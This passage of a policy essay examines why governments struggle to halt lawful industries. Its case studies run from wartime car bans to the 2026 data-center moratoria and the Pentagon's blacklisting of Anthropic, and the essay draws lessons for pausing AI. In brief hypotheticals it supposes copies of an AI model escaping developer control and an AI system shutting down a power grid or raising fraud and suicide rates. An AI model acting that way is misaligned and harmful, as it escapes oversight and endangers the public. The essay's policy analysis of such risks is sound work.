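Wartime officials took a year to decide that carmakers should stop making cars, but only about a month to make them stop. One possible reason for such delays is that companies welcome contracts and fight bans. Another is that a ban may need everyone to comply, while a research program needs only one effort to succeed. The American system of government also lets many people block changes, which helps existing businesses. Each explanation is partly true, but none applies in every case.

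### Partners and opponents

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, most influentially in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread thinly across many.

| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pay a little | Client politics: a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics: Social Security |
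| A few people pay a lot | Interest-group politics: a labor law that helps unions at employers' expense | Entrepreneurial politics: safety rules for cars |

From the drug companies' side, Operation Warp Speed was client politics. Its $18 billion came to about $55 per American, too little for most people to lobby over, while Moderna alone received hundreds of millions of dollars to develop its vaccine. The public also badly wanted the product, so the contracts had many supporters and few opponents.

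A ban on a dangerous product is usually entrepreneurial politics, meaning that a few bear the costs and many share the benefits. Suppose a ban would cost six companies $10 billion each and prevent $120 billion of harm spread across 340 million people. The benefit is twice the cost, but only about $350 a person. All six companies would hire lobbyists and lawyers to fight the ban, while hardly any citizens would hire them to support it.

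Wilson thought such measures can pass if someone acts for a public that has not organized, often by seizing on a scandal or a crisis. He called this entrepreneurial politics. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and Congress passed a law in 1966, less than a year after his book on dangerous cars appeared. If Wilson is right, concentrated losers should have most influence before a crisis, when few other people are paying attention, and again once the public has lost interest. They would lengthen the warning time and shorten the holding time, but have less effect on the weeks in between. The wartime bans fit only half of this pattern. The carmakers gave way after Pearl Harbor, as expected, but the gold-mine order survived years of lobbying.

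The best objection to this mechanism is that the government can compensate the companies that would lose money from a ban. In the example above, it could offer the six companies $70 billion, and both they and the public would be better off. All taxpayers would share the cost, and companies that would have fought the ban would have a reason to ask for one.

Agreeing on a price for a buyout is difficult because only the company knows roughly what it expects to earn, and it gains by exaggerating. The owner of an aging coal plant may settle for a modest sum, but a company that hopes to dominate a new industry will want to be paid for the profits it hopes to make. It will also ask for more if its rivals are free to continue, because it would lose its lead as well as its sales. A government with a reputation for buying out dangerous products would also give companies a reason to develop more of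 them.

Bargaining also takes time, and Congress may have to vote for the money. Officials could act faster by ordering the stop first and settling the compensation afterwards, but the company would not have agreed and might still go to court. Compensation therefore answers the objection from concentrated losses best when there are few companies and their business has a modest value that both sides can estimate.

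### One winner or full compliance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different asymmetry in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Economists had usually assumed that when several people contribute to something that benefits all of them, the result depends on the sum of their efforts. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also depend on the smallest effort (a weakest-link problem) or on the largest (a best-shot problem). A sea wall on a low-lying island is a weakest-link problem if each landowner builds one stretch, because the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Missile defense is a best-shot problem when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, since the city survives as long as the best shot hits.

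Finding a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, since one good vaccine makes up for several failures. A ban is a weakest-link problem if a single company can cause the whole harm by carrying on. Made-up numbers show how much the difference matters. If six vaccine candidates each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. If six companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

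| | Chance for each one | What the government needs | If they are independent | If they all go the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six vaccine candidates | 30% | At least one success | 88% | 30% |
| Six companies under a ban | 90% | All to comply | 53% | 90% |
| Thirty sites under a ban | 90% | All to comply | 4% | 90% |

Even very reliable compliance may not be enough when sites act independently. For a 90 percent chance that all thirty sites comply, each would need about a 99.65 percent chance of complying. Copies of an AI model outside its developer's control would add to the number of sites.

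Hirshleifer himself drew a more hopeful conclusion. He found that people left to themselves do comparatively well at weakest-link problems and worse at best-shot ones. An islander whose neighbors have all built their walls has a strong reason to finish the last stretch, because otherwise the whole island floods and everyone's work is wasted. When one person's success is enough, everybody is tempted to leave the job to someone else. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link incentive helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. But a company may gain by breaking a ban, especially if its competitors have obeyed and left it their customers. Companies would be more like the islanders if they came to fear the danger as much as the government did.

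The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that companies decide independently. Companies under a single order watch the same government and often take similar legal advice, so they are likely to obey or resist together. Suppose that four times out of five they all believe the government will enforce the order, and they all obey. The rest of the time they doubt it, and each has a 50 percent chance of obeying. Each company still obeys 90 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all six obey rises from 53 to 80 percent. For thirty sites, it rises from 4 to 80 percent.

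Operation Warp Speed used several vaccine platforms to reduce the risk that all its candidates would fail together. If the candidates could only succeed or fail together, six would be no better than one, and the ban would be more likely to work than the vaccine program. But the companies under the ban could also all stop complying at once, for example if a court suspended the order.

A second objection is that many bans can work without full compliance. If 30 similar factories pollute a river and 27 stop, the river gets 90 percent less pollution. Partial compliance can help even when one company could cause a catastrophe. Suppose six companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing one in a given month. The chance that at least one does is 5.9 percent, and it falls to 1 percent if five of them stop. The gain would be smaller if the company that ignored the ban was also the most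 careless, which is quite likely.

Building has weak links too, as the shortages at vaccine plants showed. But Operation Warp Speed could pay for spare candidates and extra plants, so that another manufacturer could make up for a failure. A government enforcing a ban cannot make up for one company's violation by getting another to comply more fully. The best-shot argument therefore holds when several actors separately control a danger and a single holdout can cause it. It gives much less reason to expect a ban to fail when the danger grows with the volume of activity, or when two or three closely watched companies control it.

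### When nobody decides

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why governments find it hard to change course. He defined a veto player as a person or institution that has to agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the more their preferences differ, the fewer changes they will all accept. A new federal law in the United States normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get to a vote. A company whose business is already lawful can avoid a ban by winning over just one of these veto players.

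But veto players can block spending as easily as they can block bans. Congress also had to approve the vaccine money, and did so quickly. An older law can also remove most veto players from the decision, as the wartime power over materials did for the gold-mine order. Once that order was in force, the difficulty of changing course helped keep it in place, because it did not need the consent of the thirty senators who wanted it withdrawn.

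Whether an activity can continue while people argue over it therefore matters more than how many of them can say no. Delay helps the company if the activity is allowed until the government acts, but it helps those who want the activity stopped if the law requires permission first.

This distinction might also answer the seemingly opposite complaint, made by many writers, that the United States blocks things far too easily and can no longer build them. Liscow (2024), in *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure*, puts the average cost of new urban transit in the United States at about $560 million per kilometer, two and a half times the average for rich countries and about six times the cost in Spain or South Korea. An extra-high-voltage power line typically takes 5 to 13 years.

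Liscow blames a shortage of skilled public staff and poor planning as well as procedure. But the history of the interstate highways suggests that the power to object matters. Their real cost per mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, and wages and materials do not explain the rise. Costs began to climb sharply around 1970, when new environmental law, court doctrine and citizens' groups gave the public more ways to challenge a project. Highways also started to cost more in rich areas than in poor ones, presumably because richer communities were better able to use the new rules. Wilson's point about organized interests applies here too, although these groups wanted to stop projects.

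Callaci and Vaheesan dispute this diagnosis in *Rethinking State Capacity*. They argue that California's high-speed rail project suffered mainly from too little money and experience, and that public participation often improves a project. They note that Florida built a detention center in the Everglades within days, with federal funding and emergency powers. In their view, the government already has the capacity to act but lacks the will to use it against wealthy interests. Several of their examples of government weakness are relevant here because they involve restraining business. Companies routinely ignore labor law, for instance, and major antitrust cases can take years.

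The two sides disagree about whether rules or political will matter more, but the Everglades case suggests that both matter. Officials were determined to build, and emergency powers let them avoid the usual procedure. But a single detention center is weak evidence about railways or power lines, which cross many properties and jurisdictions.

These complaints may fit together because delay preserves the default. A new power line needs permission from many bodies, so opponents can block it by delaying approval. An old coal plant already has its permits and can keep running for as long as its owner delays a ban. A slow government would then be bad at both starting new projects and ending old businesses. If this is right, officials should find it much easier to stop a company's next building than the one it is already using.

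### The data-center bans of 2026

American towns, counties and states have been delaying new data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Residents object to their noise and their use of water and electricity. A new data center usually needs several permits, so a government can hold it up with a moratorium, a period when officials stop accepting or approving applications. Most moratoria last 6 to 12 months, according to the dataset *Moratorium Nation*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most were meant to give officials time to write standards rather than to ban data centers outright.

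Data center bans spread fast. Burke, in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, counted more than 500 in force at the start of August. Over 150 of them passed in July, many in emergency meetings. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a similar count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. The totals depend on what one includes. A Bipartisan Policy Center report that S&P Global cites found only 54 local moratoria in July.

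The city council of Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, four days after the mayor proposed it, and it took effect immediately. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that voters favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4.

This seems to count against the argument from concentrated losses, because the data-center companies are rich and had much to lose. But the neighbors of a proposed site also have a lot at stake, and they live close enough together to organize. Wilson would have called this interest-group politics. People worried about a danger that might strike anyone in the country are more spread out, so it is harder for them to organize.

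The bans were also easy to pass because many stopped very little. Boise had no applications for mega data centers when it acted. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in restricted areas faced delay (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the frozen approval until after the pause. By October, the firm's estimate had risen to 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, across three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That estimate excludes the effect of a statewide permit freeze in Texas.

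Developers could also look elsewhere. Opponents of an individual project face a best-shot problem, because one county's refusal can stop it. Stopping construction across the country is a weakest-link problem, and several hundred separate bans are a poor way to solve it, because a company needs only one suitable place to approve its project.

### How far does the default explain them?

The moratoria mostly fit the default. For one year, New York's halts the state's discretionary environmental permits, which officials can choose to refuse, for data centers that would draw more than 50 megawatts. It exempts projects whose applications were complete before the order took effect, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. Edmond, Oklahoma, stopped accepting building and rezoning applications, and Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits.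 None of these measures required a working data center to shut down.

Projects also became harder to stop as they advanced. Barkin and colleagues calculate that builders had already started work on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. Work had not started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts expected nationally in 2028, so the analysts consider that year's projects much less secure. Even the statewide moratorium proposed by Gina Hinojosa, who challenged Greg Abbott for governor of Texas, would reportedly exempt projects under construction, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026), which relies on a CNBC report.

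Even with a permit requirement, stopping was not automatic. Officials normally have to process applications, so someone must decide to halt the process, and others can block that decision. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide data center moratorium on April 14, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, as Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* records. McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) lists other states where such bills failed or stalled, including Virginia, Georgia and New Hampshire. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul declined to sign a broader bill that both chambers had passed and instead imposed the narrower pause by executive order.

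In Texas, permitting seems to have continued after the governor ordered a pause. In August, Abbott paused data-center approvals, a move that was expected to affect about 300 large projects but miss many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Two watchdog groups then identified 35 permitting actions that regulators had taken in the weeks after a moratorium was supposed to be in place (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency insisted that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Whichever side is right, the order evidently left room for argument about what counted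 as an approval.

Several developers went to court or threatened to, with mixed results.

| Place | What the government did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Passed a moratorium | A developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it |
| Logan County, Illinois | Passed a 12-month moratorium | The local state's attorney declared it invalid, which put a $5 billion project back on course for a vote |
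| Imperial County, California | Passed an emergency moratorium | A court found too little evidence of a current and immediate threat |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | Passed a moratorium | A developer sued, saying it had already spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit |
| Hood County, Texas | Kept two projects under review | A judge dismissed the developers' suit for automatic approval |

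Hill County is the clearest counterexample to the idea that delay helps opponents of a new project. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* explains that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power, so the county probably lacked the authority to say no. The threat of damages ended its moratorium in two weeks, while a trial might have taken years. The developer later dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Logan County's ban also failed without a court ruling (Olsen 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). In Tennessee, however, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge, though Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* notes that the developer may try again.

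The Chatham case is about when a project stops depending on the government's permission. The developer claims "vested rights", a legal protection for people who have already relied on an approval. If it wins, the project will no longer depend on that permission, well before any computers are switched on. In Hood County, the developers wanted a rule under which their projects would be approved automatically, so delay would have helped them. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reports in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* that the judge's ruling let the county continue its review.

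Imperial County offers the best comparison, because its courts considered both an emergency ban and the ordinary permit process within two weeks, and opponents of a data center were more successful using the permit process than the county was in defending the ban. According to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026), the county could not show the immediate threat that an emergency moratorium requires. Earlier in September, a judge had overturned the county's approval of a data complex of nearly a million square feet because officials had wrongly exempted it from environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

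Temporary bans also end by default. Memphis rejected an 18-month pause on a tied vote, then passed a 135-day one by seven votes to five. Opponents of data centers there will need to win again if they want more time, as they did in Edmond, where the council extended its moratorium to June 2027. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March would instead halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That ban would continue if Congress did nothing, and companies would need a new law to end it.

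The default therefore explains much of the contrast between a country that struggles to build and one that struggles to stop things, but the data center cases test only half of that explanation. They show governments holding up projects that still need permission. Hardly anyone tried to close data centers already in use, so these cases don't show how hard that would have been.

In an AI crisis, the power to stop existing activity matters more than the power to block new construction. A developer with a finished data center can train a model there without the local zoning board's approval. Refusing permits for new data centers could reduce the computing power available in 2028, but it would do little about a dangerous system already running in data centers finished in 2026.

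## How fast have governments stopped lawful business?

The data-center moratoria of 2026 barely affected data centers already in use. In other fields, governments have shut down operating businesses, sometimes within days of a disaster. They have also left dangerous products on sale for years after evidence of the danger became public.

| What stopped | Warning time | Execution time | Holding time | Who had to stop | Prior licence? | Compensation? |
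|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX flights, US, 2019 | 3 days from the second crash; 4½ months from the first | Immediate | 20 months | Three US airlines | Yes | None from the government |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | 4 days from the start of the Fukushima disaster | About 3 days | Permanent | Four power companies | Yes | About €2.4 billion, ten years later |
| Most semi-automatic guns, New Zealand, 2019 | 6 days from the Christchurch attack; 22 years from an official review | Same day for most new sales; 9 months to collect the guns | No end date | Dealers and tens of thousands of owners | For owners, but not for most individual guns | Yes |
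| Business closures, US, 2020 | 8 weeks from the first confirmed US case | Hours to days | Mostly weeks or a few months | Millions of businesses | Mostly no | Partial |
| For-profit school tutoring, China, 2021 | 3 years from the first national rules | About 7 months | No end date | About 124,000 centers | Yes, since 2018 | None |
| Asbestos products, US, 1989 | 25 years from a landmark study | Planned in stages until 1997 | 27 months, for most of the ban | Makers and importers of many products | No | None |
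| Vioxx, 2004 | 4½ years from the first large trial | Immediate | Permanent | One drug company, by its own decision | Yes | None |

Officials usually count the warning time from the event that finally moved them, which makes it look short.

### Grounding an aircraft

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Three days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the aircraft from US airspace and barred US airlines from flying it anywhere. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), allowed planes already in the air to finish their flights but not to take off again.

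After the first crash, the agency had chosen a milder measure. On November 7, 2018, it told airlines to revise their flight manuals so that pilots would recognize when MCAS, software meant to prevent stalls, was wrongly pushing the nose down. The next month, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on it, and the analysis became public at a congressional hearing a year later. The Ethiopian pilots cut the electric power to the plane's stabilizer, as the emergency checklist directed, but they later switched it back on and could not recover, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Summary of Subject Matter* (2019).

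Even after the second crash, the United States was slower than most. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that regulators in dozens of countries had already acted while the FAA was still reaffirming that the plane was safe. A government review quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* found that officials were waiting for better data. They received preliminary flight data on March 11, but it was too rough to compare with the Lion Air data. On March 13, new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking suggested that the two accidents might share a cause. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing says it recommended the grounding itself that day, so we can learn little from this case about how long the FAA could have resisted a manufacturer that wanted to keep its planes flying.

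Once officials had decided to ground the MAX, the law made the ban easy to carry out. The head of the FAA can declare an emergency and issue an order that takes effect immediately, and anyone who objects has 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court. An airline that defied the order risked losing the certificate it needs to fly any of its planes. Only American, United and Southwest had the aircraft in service in the United States, and its flights would have been very hard to hide.

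The ban on the Boeing 737 MAX lasted until November 18, 2020. It took 387 aircraft out of the world's fleet and left another 470 in storage, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737 MAX Fleet's Return To Service Gains Momentum*. Airlines felt the loss less in the final months because the pandemic had reduced demand for flights.

The FAA had spent five years certifying the MAX, in a process that included 297 test flights. Certification did not prevent either crash, but it left the agency with engineers who knew the aircraft and with the power to withdraw its permission, so the FAA could ground the MAX in March 2019 without a new law.

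### Closing reactors first and paying later

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would close for three months. Some were already off for maintenance, and operators shut down the rest within about three days. At the end of June parliament voted to close the seven permanently, along with an eighth that was out of service, and to phase out the other nine by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of an energy crisis.

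The four-day figure makes Germany look faster than it was, because Germans had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. A 2002 law had scheduled an end to it, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, so officials had an earlier plan to return to. They also had a political reason to hurry, since voters in Baden-Württemberg, a state with some of the old reactors, were about to elect a new parliament.

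The shutdown orders were legally weak. State regulators used a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that lets them suspend a plant's operation when it poses a danger, but they had found no new fault in the German reactors. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state had closed the Biblis plant unlawfully, partly because it had not given the owner, RWE, a proper hearing. The reactors stayed closed because parliament's law had by then replaced the temporary orders.

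The companies had more success in winning compensation. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out but held that the state owed the owners some compensation for lost production rights and for investments made after the 2010 extension. The court found the government's first attempt at compensation inadequate, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion, which covered the wider phase-out as well as the 2011 closures.

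Germany thus avoided the delay of bargaining over compensation first. The reactors stood idle while the dispute over what the owners were due went on for a decade. Other governments could do the same if they were willing to face a large bill later. This approach would work less well where a court could quickly suspend the order or a company could move its business abroad.

### Guns and shops

A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on March 15, 2019. Six days later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons. An order that took effect the same afternoon moved the weapons into a stricter licence class, so most people could no longer buy them while parliament prepared the law. Parliament passed the ban on April 10 by 119 votes to 1.

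Collecting the guns took until December. The government offered owners up to 95 percent of a weapon's price, depending on its condition, and police took in or paid to modify about 60,000. Nobody knows what share of the total that was, because New Zealand licensed gun owners but did not register most rifles. The ban on possession needed the cooperation of every owner, not just the few hundred dealers covered by a ban on sales. The danger had been known since at least 1997, when Thomas Thorp, a retired judge, recommended much tighter controls on these weapons in an official review.

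The American closures of March 2020, Aschenbrenner's example, affected far more people. On March 16, health officials in six counties around San Francisco ordered most businesses to close, effective that midnight. California followed on March 19 and New York on March 22. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later counted 42 states and territories that had ordered residents to stay at home by the end of May. The first American case was confirmed on January 20, so officials had about eight weeks' warning.

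Congress approved the relief money after the first closures. The law that President Trump signed on March 27 included $349 billion in loans to small businesses, which they would not have to repay if they spent most of the money on wages. The money ran out in less than two weeks, and Congress added more. Owners could not know in mid-March that they would get any relief, so the loans can't explain why they obeyed at first. The loans may explain why more owners did not defy the orders in April. The closures were short anyway, and Georgia began letting gyms and hair salons reopen on April 24.

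Much of the 2020 shutdown was also voluntary. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare customer visits in neighboring places with different rules. Visits fell by about 60 percent, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Most of the drop came from people choosing to stay home. Closing costs a restaurant much less when it is already empty. A popular AI product would probably keep its customers until it was banned, unless they came to fear it.

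### An industry that China closed

No disaster prompted China's ban on for-profit tutoring. Officials disliked the cost to parents and the pressure on children, and in 2018 they issued national rules requiring tutoring centers to have a license. On July 24, 2021, the Communist Party and the government published a much harsher policy. Companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education had to become nonprofits. They could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach those subjects on weekends or during holidays.

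By February 2022 the education ministry reported that the number of centers had fallen from about 124,000 to under 10,000, and that 34 of 263 online companies remained. New Oriental, one of the largest firms, dismissed 60,000 people. Nobody compensated the companies or their shareholders. Some teaching continued illegally in private homes, often at higher prices, because parents still wanted their children to do well in the same exams.

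So a state can close a large and profitable industry without a shocking event or a payment. China's leaders did not have to win votes in a divided legislature or defend the closure in an independent court, as American officials would. Even so, they took three years to move from regulating the industry to dismantling it.

### Asbestos and Vioxx

Doctors had known since the 1930s that asbestos dust scars the lungs. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study showing that insulation workers died of lung cancer far more often than other men. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 1979 that it was considering a ban and issued one in July 1989, to take effect in stages until 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

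The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024, after Congress had changed the law, and it gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to stop using it. Little asbestos was still being used by then. American consumption peaked in 1973 and had fallen by about 90% by 1989, partly because sick workers were suing the manufacturers. The threat of damages helped reduce the danger while the regulator was still collecting evidence, but too late to protect people who had already breathed the dust.

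Asbestos was allowed by default, so the EPA had to prove its case before anyone had to stop using it. The opposite rule applied to the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck could not sell until the FDA approved it in May 1999. In March 2000, Merck learned from a trial that patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. The company argued that the older drug might be protecting people's hearts. The FDA spent two years discussing the wording of the label before adding the findings in April 2002. Vioxx remained on sale and earned $2.5 billion in 2003.

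Merck itself withdrew Vioxx, with immediate effect, on September 30, 2004, after another trial showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. The regulator was dealing with one company and one licensed product, as the FAA was with Boeing, but it never ordered a stop, partly because the harm was harder to see than a plane crash. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and no doctor could tell which patients would have had one without Vioxx. Only a comparison of large groups revealed the danger.

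### Stopping only what the government pays for

A government that cannot ban something can still refuse to fund or buy it. It can usually do so quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement to change its own spending, but anyone with other funding may continue.

President Clinton ran into this limit in 1997. In late February, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. On March 4, Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. In June he proposed a law that would have bound them, but Congress never passed a ban. In 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a private company in Massachusetts, announced that it had made cloned human embryos for medical research, which the funding ban could not stop. No one is known to have cloned a baby, but hardly anyone wanted to, so this doesn't show that Clinton's measures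 worked.

Research on dangerous viruses followed a similar course. In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, one Dutch and one American, had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government paused new funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding from any source to pause voluntarily. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when officials adopted a system for reviewing such projects individually.

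President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous experiments again on May 5, 2025. In the order, he acknowledged that federal funding rules do not cover everyone. He gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for research done without federal money and told them to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority. Researchers who break the funding rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. This penalty would be severe for a university but would hardly affect a laboratory with a rich private backer.

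Funding bans work better in virology, where governments pay for much of the research, than they would in AI, where private investors pay for frontier models. The US government's financial influence over an AI company comes mainly from being a customer, and it used that influence against Anthropic in February 2026.

### The boycott of Anthropic

In the contract dispute, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and ban it, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply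 the model without restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though those that depended on it would have six months. Most of the agencies that ended their use gave the order within hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from a platform that other agencies use, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude on its systems. The Treasury no longer had the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days. Agencies that had built Claude into classified work had to find a replacement before they could switch it off, unlike those that hardly used it.

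None of this stopped Anthropic from training models or serving other customers. About an hour after the president's post, Hegseth tried to go further, announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A boycott that customers and suppliers must join comes close to a ban, at least for a company that sells mainly to large businesses.

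Congress created the supply-chain power to guard against sabotage, and the Pentagon had never before used it against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Because the Pentagon relied on two separate statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts later disagreed.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
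|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The president's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the label under a defense procurement law | The label under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| First decision | March 26: suspended all three measures | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
| Ruling on the merits | August 27: held the measures unlawful | September 25: upheld the label, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after both social media posts. The day after Hegseth signed the label, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also held that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott the company.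 But the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In Washington, the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In April, the court had refused to suspend the label after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to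 rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government-wide boycott lasted 27 days before Lin suspended it, while the Pentagon's label has been in force for nine months. After the first rulings, MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it in other work.

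The government's lawyer said in court that the Pentagon had chosen the label over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could have simply stopped buying the product. Lin found no sign of urgency, and officials had used Claude under the same restrictions for two years. The episode is a poor guide to how the government would handle a dangerous model, since the Pentagon was trying to get more use out of Claude. It does show that agencies can drop an AI product within hours if they don't depend on it, and why officials should write down their reasons before they announce a punishment. The government needed a different power to take a model away from everyone else, and it found one that June in export controls.

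### What the fast stops have in common

The regulators who grounded the MAX and closed the German reactors were dealing with licensed activities, a handful of companies and machines too large to hide. They acted after widely televised disasters and presented the stops as temporary. The halt to deepwater drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill had the same features. The wartime ban on making cars had some of them, since there were few carmakers and Pearl Harbor had shocked the country.

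A licence seems to matter most for execution time, because it gives officials a legal power they can use the same day and a penalty that companies fear. It matters much less for warning time, because someone still has to decide that the evidence is good enough, as Vioxx and the months between the two MAX crashes show. A shocking event makes that decision easier, but the FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash.

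The number of companies matters less than the difficulty of getting every one to comply might suggest. New Zealand, the American states and China all stopped activities that involved thousands of people or businesses. But New Zealand paid gun owners, most American customers had already stopped coming on their own, and China's government faced little organized resistance. In any case, a few thousand hidden rifles or secret tutors did not defeat the purpose of a ban.

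Calling a stop temporary makes it easier to accept, because the owner can hope to reopen. It also lets officials act on weaker evidence, as the FAA did when it grounded the MAX to investigate whether two crashes had a shared cause. A temporary stop can still become permanent, as it did for Germany's power companies.

Like reactor operators, the leading AI companies are few and easy to find. But no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model, so a regulator would not start with the kind of licensing power the FAA has. The speed of the response would also depend on the type of harm. If an AI system shut down a power grid, officials would probably face the same pressure as after a plane crash. A model that slightly raised the rate of fraud or suicide among its users would be more like Vioxx, and its developer could dispute the statistics for years.

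### The cases people remember

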